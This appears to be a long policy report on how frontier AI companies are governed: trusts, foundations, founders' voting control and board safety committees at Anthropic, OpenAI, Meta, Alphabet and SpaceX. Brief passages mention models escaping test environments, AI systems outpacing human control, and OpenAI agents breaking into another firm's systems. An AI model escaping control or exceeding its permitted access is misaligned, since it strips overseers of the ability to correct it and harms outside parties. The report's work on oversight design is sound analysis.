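Critics usually worry that these bodies will do too little, because the companies need investors' money and so must avoid upsetting them. Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that these bodies could also do too much. The pair found only one earlier company where self-appointed guardians of a mission could overrule investors in this way, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board led by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

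In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the license of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. Unilever then faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several US states sold its securities. The next year Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely, so the directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what the board wanted.

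Fried and Reiter count the OpenAI board's short-lived dismissal of Altman in 2023 as a second failure of this kind. But the later review did not trace the dismissal to safety concerns, so the dismissal is a doubtful example of guardians damaging their own mission. Three companies, one of which is not an AI company, are also too few to support a general rule. The more useful lesson from Ben & Jerry's is that Unilever could work around the directors without removing any of them, because it kept control of operations and finances.

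Managers at Anthropic have a similar advantage over the trustees. Under the 2026 prospectus, the trustees still have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so they would have to persuade the directors they had appointed to do it, or appoint new ones who would. That could work in a long dispute over safety. It would be too slow for a release decision due within days, unless the company had already agreed to ask for the trustees' approval, as it has for some decisions under its safety framework.

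Trustees who pushed too hard could also lose their powers. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried calls the shareholders' ability to end the trust a "kill switch" and argues that it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees will back off if investors strongly object. That should reassure investors but worry anyone relying on the trust to resist them. In 2024, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked, and had not published the trust's details. Two years later, Fried and Reiter wrote that the full details of the kill switch were still not public.

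Fried was speaking in June 2026, before Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that its seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through Founder LLC. If those votes count towards ending the trust, outside investors could not end it without the founders. With a threshold of 85%, the founders could end it with the support of about 70% of the remaining votes. The founders' votes would then protect the trustees from outside investors but make them more dependent on the founders, who include the chief executive whom the trustees may need to restrain.

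The founders also helped to select the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence, and he called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". One founder also has a role in choosing directors. Because the trustees can elect a majority of the board, Nasdaq's rules do not require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee. The company used that exemption to give a seat on the committee to its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

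Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance plans. In its own account of the trust, it called the structure an experiment that it was not yet ready to hold up as an example for others. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, has said its role is to appoint directors who will balance the company's commitments to shareholders and to its mission. By that description, the trust would succeed by choosing directors well, and outsiders might never see the trustees resist anything.

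### The Foundation's wealth

The OpenAI Foundation faces commercial pressure because it owns a stake in OpenAI. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned to spend on charitable work in a year.

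The directors would not personally receive that money, and the company's charter bars them from considering shareholders' returns when they decide on safety. But they could still favor speed because they sincerely believe that a richer Foundation would do more good. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain notes that two of the directors, Vélez and Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

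Some evidence suggests that the Foundation can slow the business down. Kolter testified in a 2026 trial that his committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. This is stronger evidence than anything public about Anthropic's trustees, but without the dates, reasons or lengths of the delays, outsiders cannot tell whether they hurt OpenAI's business much. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for things they were willing to give.

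The Foundation's capacity to oversee the company is also in doubt. In early September 2026 it had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had staff dedicated to oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation does not need to do, but that is still an odd description of a body that can appoint every director.

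OpenAI says its structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The Foundation welcomed Christiano as an independent voice and said its governance was stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. Christiano wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

Even a trust or foundation that resisted every pressure could restrain only its own company. Fried and Reiter expect that competitors without such a body would rush to take any profitable opportunity that company gave up.

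### What to look for in the documents

A company's summary of its structure will usually tell a reader who appoints the directors. The exceptions are in longer documents.

- **Anthropic's charter.** Find the current supermajority for changing the trust, and check which shares count towards it. The most important detail is whether the founders' 50.1% is included.
- **The trust agreement.** If Anthropic publishes it, look for how many trustees must agree before they can act, whether anyone can remove a trustee during a term, and what happens when seats stay empty.
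- **OpenAI's charter and any future prospectus.** Check whether the Class N rights and the limit on shareholder removals would survive a stock market listing. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement in order to list at a good price. Also check the size of the Foundation's stake. If it fell to 15%, shareholders who wanted to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes would need about 78% of the other votes, down from 90%.
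- **The contract between OpenAI and the Foundation.** The company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. The contract is not public, but OpenAI could disclose how many people work on oversight.
- **Lists of directors and trustees.** Count the people who serve only on the appointing body, and look up their other employers. A director whose own company buys a lot from the AI developer may be independent under its rules and still have a reason to avoid a quarrel.

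## Founders and owners who hold most of the votes

Founders hold most of the votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, which have no trust or foundation above their directors. At Anthropic, the founders have a majority on most matters the trust does not decide. Other shareholders at these companies can complain, sue or sell, but they cannot outvote the founders. Whether directors protect a safety team therefore depends heavily on what one person or a small group wants.

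### How a small stake becomes a majority

Founders' supervoting shares commonly carry ten votes each but have the same claim on profits as the public's one-vote shares. Suppose a founder holds 10 ten-vote shares and everyone else holds 100 one-vote shares. Each side then has 100 votes, though the founder owns only 10/110, or 9.1%, of the company. A larger stake would give the founder a majority of the votes. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *e* of the company, all in ten-vote shares, has 10*e* / (1 + 9*e*) of the votes. A 5% stake gives 34% of the votes, and a 20% stake gives 71%.

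Non-voting shares further reduce the stake a founder needs to hold most of the votes, because the company can sell them to raise money without giving anyone else more votes. If half of the shares held by other people had no vote, the founder would need only 4.8% of the company.

Stock exchanges call a company "controlled" when one holder or group can elect most of its directors. They let such a company opt out of some governance rules, including the rule that only independent directors may choose board candidates and set executives' pay.

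### Anthropic's Class F share

Anthropic's share structure separates votes from ownership more completely than ten-vote shares do. The seven founders get 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters from a single Class F share held by Founder LLC. That share has no claim on profits. Holders of ordinary Class A shares, including the founders, split the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express. Large business partners such as cloud companies may hold Class N shares, which generally have no vote.

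Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore control it. Those four would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if the other three founders and every public shareholder voted against them. Benjamin Mann, who joined in January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

Ten-vote shares would have given these founders a much less secure majority. The prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven of them, including some stock options and shares they have not yet received. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, when the shares closed 17% above their $83 offer price. That implies about 18 billion shares, so the founders own around 9%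 of the company. With ten votes per share, they would have had about 51% of the votes. They have pledged to give 80% of their personal stakes to charity, which would have reduced their share of the votes to about 16%.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the voting power of Anthropic's Class F share does not depend on how much of the company the founders own, and new shares cannot dilute it. Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic wanted the extra votes to help protect its founders from outside shareholders' pressure.

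The Class F share applies to some matters and not others.

- **It covers** three of the seven board seats, shareholder proposals and other general shareholder votes. It also makes a hostile takeover harder. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three seats.
- **It does not cover** the other four seats, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills.

If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, his fellow founders could still keep him on the board, because their votes decide who holds his seat. Neither side can remove the other's directors, so both sides could stay on the same board for years after a serious dispute about safety.

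A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed "for cause", according to The Straits Times. The founders' extra votes begin to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. With three members left, two people could direct a majority of the votes. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports. Staggered terms would slow ordinary shareholders' use of any power they had gained.

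### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and board chair, holds 60.8% of the shareholder votes, according to the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Nearly all of his votes come from shares that carry ten votes each and make up about 13.5% of the company. If the shares he sold converted to one-vote shares, as is usual, he could sell nearly a third of his holding and still have a majority of the votes.

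Alphabet's votes are less concentrated. Larry Page has 27.4% and Sergey Brin has 25.3%, according to Alphabet (2026). Together they have a majority, but if they disagreed, other shareholders would decide the outcome. Both are directors, but neither is chief executive.

Their economic stakes are harder to calculate because Alphabet's list of its main owners leaves out its non-voting Class C shares. Alphabet's annual report, *Form 10-K*, lists 5,438 million Class C shares. Brin held about 360 million of them in February 2026, according to FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), which brings his total stake to about 6% of the company. Adding Page's ten-vote shares gives the pair at least 9%. Shareholders who proposed equal voting rights put the pair's combined stake below 12%, in a proposal published in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet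 Inc.)*.

Elon Musk's control of SpaceX, xAI's parent company, is the strongest of the three. Fortune (2026) reported that he would have about 82.4% of the votes after the company's stock market listing. SpaceX then sold its underwriters all the extra shares on offer, which lowered his share of the votes by about a tenth of a percentage point. Some accounts give 79%, which predates the final terms, or 84%, which counts shares that Musk has an option to buy.

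Musk can also vote 1.3 billion shares that he has not yet earned. To earn 1 billion of them, he must raise SpaceX's market value through a series of targets up to $7.5 trillion and establish a colony on Mars with at least a million people, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The rest depend on other market-value targets and on building very large data centers away from Earth. The unearned shares carry about 20% of the company's votes, and without them Musk would still have about 78%.

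| Company | Who holds the votes | Share of votes | Share of the company | Can they replace most directors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, plus their own Class A votes | About 9% | No, the trust elects four of seven |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13.5% | Yes |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% together | Roughly 9% to 12% together | Yes, if they agree |
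| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 82% | About 46%, or 40% without unearned shares | Yes |

The figures for Meta and Alphabet are from April 2026. The SpaceX figures show its ownership just after its June listing, and the Anthropic figures are from its November listing. The shares of each company are calculated from filings and rounded, except for the upper estimate for Alphabet.

SpaceX's charter gives Musk two further protections, according to *Space Exploration Technologies*, a later version of the company's prospectus. Holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any of those shares exist, so they would choose five members of an eight-person board. Musk has more than 90% of the Class B shares, so he could keep this power even if he sold enough shares to lose his overall majority. Removing him as chief executive, chairman or director also requires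 a majority of the Class B votes. Investors who objected to the arrangement wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" he could be fired only if he voted against himself.

Meta and SpaceX also use the controlled-company exemptions differently. Meta reports in its proxy statement that all its board committees are made up of independent directors. SpaceX said it would not follow the independence rule for its pay and nominating committee. One of that committee's three expected members, Antonio Gracias, runs an investment firm that has leased about $20 billion of equipment to xAI subsidiaries. A committee without such ties would be better placed to question Musk, but at either company the founder could replace directors who questioned him too much.

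### The case for founder control

The strongest reason to let founders keep control is that safety can be expensive. A founder who cannot lose a shareholder vote can delay a model, spend more on testing or give up a product without worrying that investors will replace the board. Meta's directors argue more broadly that the company's share structure lets them focus on the long term.

Pressure for short-term profits seems to make some companies less safe. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied injury records from US workplaces. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies that met or barely beat forecasts also tended to have heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending. Caskey and Ozel did not test whether founder control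 prevents this, but their findings support the claim that safety staff face a pressure worth protecting them from.

Anthropic's founders have given up some revenue. According to its prospectus, the company chose not to develop image and video generators, which could have been commercially attractive, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. Because it made that choice before the Class F share existed, the decision is evidence about the founders' priorities but doesn't show whether they needed 50.1% of the votes to act on them. The choice may also have made commercial sense, since Anthropic sells mostly to other businesses.

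Voting control also cannot protect a founder from all financial pressure. Shareholders who cannot win a vote can sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares. The company still has to pay suppliers and lenders. NDTV Profit put Anthropic's cloud liabilities at $750 billion. Before SpaceX's listing, Fortune reported that the company had already committed more than three-quarters of the money it would raise, mostly to repay debt and buy radio spectrum. Such obligations could make a six-month delay unaffordable at either company, even if the founder could survive a shareholder revolt over it.

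Founders may also have personal reasons to want growth. Musk's unearned shares depend on raising SpaceX's market value and building vast computing capacity, and none of the published conditions rewards safety. This may give him more reason to hurry than most chief executives have, even though his job is more secure.

### The case against it

Holding most of the votes also protects a founder who ignores safety. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety on its platforms. According to The Straits Times, the company had spent years pushing back against shareholder activists who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. The activists wanted more caution, but the founder had the votes to refuse. One vote per share might not have changed the outcome, since many investors also profited from the platforms, but it would have given the activists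 a chance to win.

The smaller a controlling person's economic stake, the less they lose when caution or recklessness reduces the company's value. If a decision reduced that value by $10 billion, Zuckerberg would lose about $1.4 billion and Musk about $4.6 billion, counting his unearned shares. Any four of Anthropic's founders would together lose about $500 million. In each case, other investors would bear most of the loss, whether it came from delaying a model or from a gamble that failed. A failed gamble might also do far more harm to people outside the company.

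The claim that nobody can overrule a founder is most accurate at SpaceX and Meta, where one person has the votes and also runs the company. At Alphabet, Page needs Brin's agreement or a lot of other support. Each Anthropic founder needs the support of three other founders, and together they face a board majority that they did not elect. But Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI together and have worked closely for years, so they may share blind spots, and four who agree may not have judged the matter independently.

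Courts can restrain a controlling founder, but how much depends on where the company is incorporated and what its rules say. A suit accusing Meta's directors of failing to oversee Zuckerberg and another executive on privacy settled for $190 million in November 2025, according to a shareholder proposal in Meta's proxy statement. At SpaceX, shareholders need 3% of the company to bring a suit on its behalf, which is $30 billion of shares if the company is worth $1 trillion. SpaceX's bylaws also rule out jury trials for internal disputes and allow group lawsuits only if the company agrees. A SpaceX shareholder who believed that directors had ignored warnings about an xAI model would therefore be much less likely than a Meta shareholder to get the case before a judge.

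A founder who sincerely cares about safety could still believe a safeguard works when the evidence for it is thin. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared founder and professional chief executives at US companies in the S&P 1500 index. The founders used more optimistic language and were more likely to issue profit forecasts that turned out too high.

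Despite their overconfidence, founders have been good for investors on average. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, found that shares in large US companies led by their founders returned about 4.4% a year more than expected between 1993 and 2002, after allowing for differences between the companies. Founders also invested more in research. But share returns leave out most of the harm a company does to outsiders, so high returns are weak evidence of good judgment about catastrophic risks.

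### Research on concentrated ownership

Studies of pollution are closer to the problem at AI companies, because pollution mostly harms people who have no vote in the company. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) compared 194 US companies that had to report their toxic emissions. Companies under family control had better environmental records, especially where their operations were concentrated in one area. The researchers think this is because families care about their reputation among their neighbors. Among companies without a controlling family, those whose chief executives owned more shares had worse records, so a large personal stake did not by itself make managers more careful.

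*Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) found, using US greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016, that independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute and to incur environmental penalties. Private companies backed by investment firms did no better than listed companies. This fits the idea that freedom from investors can help. But among listed companies, those with larger boards and more mutual fund ownership had lower emissions, which suggests outside scrutiny can help too.

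Research on companies with unequal voting rights has concentrated on harm to shareholders, and its results are less favorable to founders. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) studied US companies where insiders' share of the votes exceeded their economic stake. Where that gap was wider, chief executives received higher pay and more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that the value of US companies from 1995 to 2002 tended to rise with insiders' economic stake and fall with their share of the votes. Meta's board says that "various studies" have found unequal voting does not hinder performance, but does not name them.

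None of this research shows that changing a company's voting rules would change its safety record. Founders are more likely to keep control of some kinds of business than others, and researchers can adjust for only some of those differences. The family companies in the pollution study also differ from Meta and SpaceX in that a factory owner may meet the people living downstream, whereas an AI model could harm people anywhere.

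AI companies also face a risk that these studies could not measure well. Injuries and emissions happen every year, so researchers can compare hundreds of companies and managers can learn from small failures. A catastrophe caused by an AI model might happen once or never, and a reckless founder could have a spotless record until then. Still, the studies justify some doubt about any company that offers its founder's control as evidence of safety. An investor or new director could ask for an example of the founder accepting a safety team's advice even though it substantially hurt the business, and ask what happened to the people who gave it.

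## Setting up a board safety committee

Meta and SpaceX, whose founders cannot lose a shareholder vote, are among the six companies committed to the White House Accord, so even these founders may soon face a board committee on safety. How much such a committee can achieve depends on choices the board makes when creating it. The board usually records these choices in a charter, a short document that sets out the committee's duties and powers.

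A committee can study test results more closely than a full board, which has many other subjects to cover. But the other directors may then stop paying attention to safety. A charter can reduce this risk by requiring the committee to report to the full board after every meeting, not only when something has gone wrong.

### How OpenAI's committee changed

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, soon after the company began training a new frontier model. According to OpenAI (2024), the members were four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior staff, including the heads of security and alignment science. Six of the nine worked for the company, and Altman was the boss of the other five. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, which also included Altman. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of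 the company's safeguards.

Fortune (2024) expected Sam Altman's role on OpenAI's safety committee to draw scrutiny. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's alignment research, had just resigned after long disagreements with its leaders over priorities. A chief executive on a safety committee helps judge his own plans, and staff who doubt those plans have to say so in front of him. The argument for including him is that he knows the business best and can commit the company to a change immediately. A committee can get most of that benefit by inviting him to only part of each meeting.

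After the 90-day review, OpenAI removed Sam Altman from its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The board's chair, Bret Taylor, and the staff experts also left the committee, TIME reported. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September that the SSC would become an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who had joined the board a month earlier. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Together with the full board, the SSC could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

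The committee's position became more secure when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI keeps the committee in the nonprofit, so the commercial company's directors cannot abolish it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the nonprofit must notify the Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority.

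### What the committee covers

A board could limit its safety committee to release decisions or have it also cover training, internal use, security and accidents. The narrower remit keeps the committee's workload small and makes clear when it should act. But a model can do harm before release, and by release the company has usually spent so much on the model that stopping is expensive.

The SSC's formal remit covers OpenAI's safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models. Oversight of development is important for the danger that most worries its newest member, Paul Christiano. He joined in September 2026 because he thinks AI may soon automate AI research, and that the resulting systems could improve so fast that people permanently lose control of them. He puts the risk of such a catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and says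 these numbers express his own beliefs rather than the output of a precise model. He thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development when necessary. The dangerous period he describes could begin inside a company while its unreleased models were doing research, so a committee that reviewed only releases could miss it entirely.

OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", as the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a critical report published shortly before Christiano joined. The definition matters because the California agreement bars the company's directors and the members of the SSC from considering shareholders' returns when they decide safety and security issues. On those issues, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of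 humanity.

Suppose managers want to shorten a test by two weeks to launch before a competitor. Directors must ignore the extra revenue if this counts as a safety decision, but may consider it if managers call it a scheduling decision. Not For Private Gain also asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could reasonably count as either a safety or a commercial matter.

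Even when everyone agrees that the rule applies, a director can use it to defend the decision that serves shareholders. For example, a director who wants an early release can argue that people will benefit from having the model sooner, or that the revenue will pay for work that serves humanity. Either argument could be sincere. The rule still helps, because directors have to argue from the public's interests and a colleague can ask them for evidence.

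A charter can avoid much of this uncertainty by listing what must go to the committee. The list might include:

- the start of any training run above a stated size;
- the first wide internal use of a new model;
- changes to the safety framework;
- any case of a model escaping its test environment;
- large cuts to the safety team.

No list will cover everything, so the committee, not the managers, should decide whether an unlisted matter counts as safety. A remit is probably too narrow if the committee's agenda contains only product launches, or if members learn about accidents from the news. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC knew about earlier failures at OpenAI before the company's agents broke into another firm's systems in July 2026.

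### What it can stop

A safety committee may have the power to advise, approve or halt. In practice, these powers differ in what happens when the committee is slow, badly informed or divided.

| Power | If the committee does nothing | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | The company goes ahead | Members can be frank without holding up the business | Managers ignore the advice |
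| Approve | The company has to wait | Managers must bring their evidence to the committee | A busy committee approves what it has not studied |
| Halt | The company goes ahead | Members can save their effort for serious cases | The committee hears of the problem too late |

OpenAI's SSC has all three powers. Under the California agreement, a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can also require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, the strongest measure the agreement mentions. The approval right might also cover halting a training run, but outsiders have little basis for telling, because the contract is not public and the agreement describes the right only as consistent with what OpenAI was already doing.

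The committee may halt a release even when the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own framework. A company sets its thresholds in advance for dangers it has already thought of, but a model might be dangerous in some other way or pass a poor test. Without this power, managers could answer any objection by pointing out that the model had passed. However, managers cannot fully predict what the committee will accept, and a committee with so much discretion could be inconsistent. Written reasons for each decision would help with both problems.

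Staff also need to know that the committee can require safety measures. In September 2026, OpenAI's main safety framework still dated from April 2025, before the restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework did not mention that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had this power or that it belonged to the nonprofit.

A committee's formal powers are of little use if its members are afraid to use them. A company that announces a launch date before its committee has met is assuming approval, and members then can't refuse without embarrassing the company. The committee can prevent this by prohibiting any announcement of a date until it has finished its review. It can also ask for more information or another test, which is easier than refusing and has sometimes been enough to delay a model at OpenAI.

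### Who sits on it

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board. A chair normally has a lot of influence over a board's agenda, so it is particularly useful that neither committee member is an Anthropic manager.

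A committee of three to five members would be safer than one of two. Two people can meet at short notice, which suits a company that sometimes makes release decisions in days, but they have no majority if they disagree, and if one is ill or has a conflict of interest, the other must decide alone. The committee's influence also depends on whether its charter lets it delay a release or only advise the board. Anthropic's safety framework requires the full board and the trustees to approve certain risky decisions.

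Committee members should at least be independent of management, but they may still have conflicts of interest if they have ties to customers, suppliers or investors, or sit on the board whose decisions they review. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were directors of OpenAI's commercial company when the restructuring took effect. If all three still sit on that board and on the SSC, only two of the committee's five members, Kolter and Christiano, have no vote on the company's board.

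Members who are further from the company may also know less about it. To address this, the California agreement lets the SSC's chair, Kolter, attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, and anything else it sends them about safety. The agreement does not entitle him to see information the directors don't receive, such as a bad test result that managers keep from the company's board.

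A charter should also specify who can remove a member from the committee. A board can often take a difficult member off the committee but keep them as a director, which attracts less attention than dismissing them from the board. OpenAI's nonprofit must tell the Attorney General about material changes to the SSC's authority, but the agreement has no similar rule for changes to the SSC's membership.

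Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX face the same choices under the accord. The quickest way to comply would be to give the work to an existing committee, such as the audit committee, which is used to questioning managers and outside auditors. But companies generally choose audit committee members for their financial knowledge, and those members would have to divide their time between safety and the accounts. At SpaceX, the harder problem may be finding members without business ties like those of Antonio Gracias, whose firm leases equipment to xAI.

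### Expertise

OpenAI's safety committee became independent in September 2024 but lost some expertise, because the five staff members who left it had worked with the company's models directly. Of the four directors who remained, only Kolter was an AI researcher. When he joined the board, OpenAI (2024) said his work was mainly on AI safety, alignment and the reliability of machine learning systems. The staff could still brief the committee, which is better than letting them vote on their own work. But a committee with one specialist depends heavily on that person, especially if he is also the chair.

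Christiano's appointment reduced that problem. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a widely used method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded a nonprofit that does alignment research, and he has tested frontier models for the US government. This experience makes him unusually well qualified to notice when a test is missing or a reassuring result has another explanation. Having worked at OpenAI, he also knows some of the people he oversees. A company that appoints a former employee to such a committee should disclose whether that person still owns any of its shares.

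He also has a possible conflict of interest through his government job as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI companies' models. The OpenAI Foundation said in a footnote that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal appears to apply to his government work, since that is his title there and he could do almost nothing on the SSC if it applied to the committee. It keeps him from judging OpenAI or its competitors for the government, but the government also loses one of its most experienced testers for that work.

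Anthropic chose members with experience of other industries. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic. Drug companies regularly have to decide whether they have enough evidence to sell a product that might hurt people, and regulators can refuse approval. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors* reports that Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before he worked in the White House. Both men have probably learned to distrust optimistic presentations. But neither has a background in AI research, so they may not spot technical mistakes that the company's staff have missed.

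The best committee would probably include at least two people who can read the raw test results and check each other, and others who know how large organizations hide bad news. When a committee lacks expertise, its minutes tend to record questions about process and timing but none about whether a test could have detected the danger.

### Time, staff and money

Every SSC member is a part-time director, and Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's committee, also runs Novartis. Suppose a developer makes six major release decisions a year, and a member needs two days for each to read the papers, question the testers and meet. That takes 12 days a year, and another half day a month on training, internal use and accidents brings the total to 18. A serious incident could easily double that. Someone with a demanding full-time job might manage 18 days but would struggle to find several in the same week.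 A board should therefore ask candidates how much time they could free up at short notice, and pay them enough to justify it.

Staff could do much of this work for committee members. One or two people who answered to the committee could read full test reports, keep track of unresolved concerns and prepare questions for managers. Without staff, members rely on papers managers write. By September 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit had hired people to make grants but, as far as Not For Private Gain could tell, nobody dedicated to oversight. Christiano adds knowledge to the SSC, but as another part-time member he does not replace staff.

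The nonprofit can fix this, because its board has the final say on what support the company must provide. That support is free to the nonprofit and can include employees, research and AI models, so a shortage of staff would be at least partly the nonprofit's own choice. However, most of its board members are also directors of the company and might be reluctant to demand help that is expensive for the company.

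Borrowed employees know the systems and can start at once, but they will eventually return to managers whose work they have criticized. People the nonprofit hires directly would be freer to criticize but would take longer to learn where to look. A committee could use both, with its own employee in charge. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish specific figures for the SSC's funding and staff, so outsiders can track them from year to year.

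A committee also needs money that it can spend without management's approval. If members need the finance chief's permission to hire a specialist, managers can slow an investigation into their own decisions. At little cost to a large developer, a charter could set a yearly budget and let the committee exceed it in an emergency, provided that it tells the full board afterwards.

### Outside advice

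When OpenAI set up the SSC, it said it would retain outside experts to support the committee, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce was already advising OpenAI on security. An adviser who knows the company can be useful quickly, but may hesitate to criticize a client that could offer more work. A committee should be able to choose its own advisers, and they should report to the committee before managers see a draft.

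Anthropic has given a similar power to its trustees. Since April 2026, its safety framework has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Anthropic says that it selects the reviewers but the trustees must approve them, so the trustees can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company. Anthropic says it must also brief the trustees regularly, which should help them notice when a review is needed.

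A safety committee that might one day halt a valuable product should find its own lawyer beforehand. The company's lawyers represent the company, and in a dispute they will usually take instructions from its managers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

### Should the law require a committee?

Boards can usually weaken or abolish committees that they created voluntarily. This is a strong argument for Fan and Nguyen's 2025 proposal that corporate law require AI startups to have a board safety committee. A legal requirement would also cover companies whose founders would never set one up, and cautious companies would not have to worry that competitors were saving time by not having one.

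Audit committees are a precedent in US law. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron and WorldCom frauds, companies listed on US exchanges must generally have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, and controlled companies are not exempt. The committee hires and oversees the outside auditor, can hire its own advisers, and decides how much the company must pay both. It must also give employees a way to raise concerns about accounting. A safety committee with the same rights would have less trouble getting money and advice than the committees AI companies have designed for themselves.

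An audit committee chaired by a former accounting professor did not prevent the fraud at Enron. Audit committees can at least rely on detailed accounting standards and a licensed profession to apply them, while a safety committee would mostly be checking the company against a framework that the company wrote. If one state's corporate law required safety committees, some companies might incorporate elsewhere, and a rule for listed companies would not cover OpenAI until it sold shares to the public.

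A small startup could find the requirement difficult to meet. A board with two founders and one investor has nobody independent to put on the committee, so the company would need new directors before it had much revenue. A law could avoid this by applying only above a certain level of revenue or computing power, as California's law on frontier AI does for its strictest duties. Even a weak legal requirement would make it harder for a board to abolish its committee after a disagreement, when the committee is most needed.

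### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

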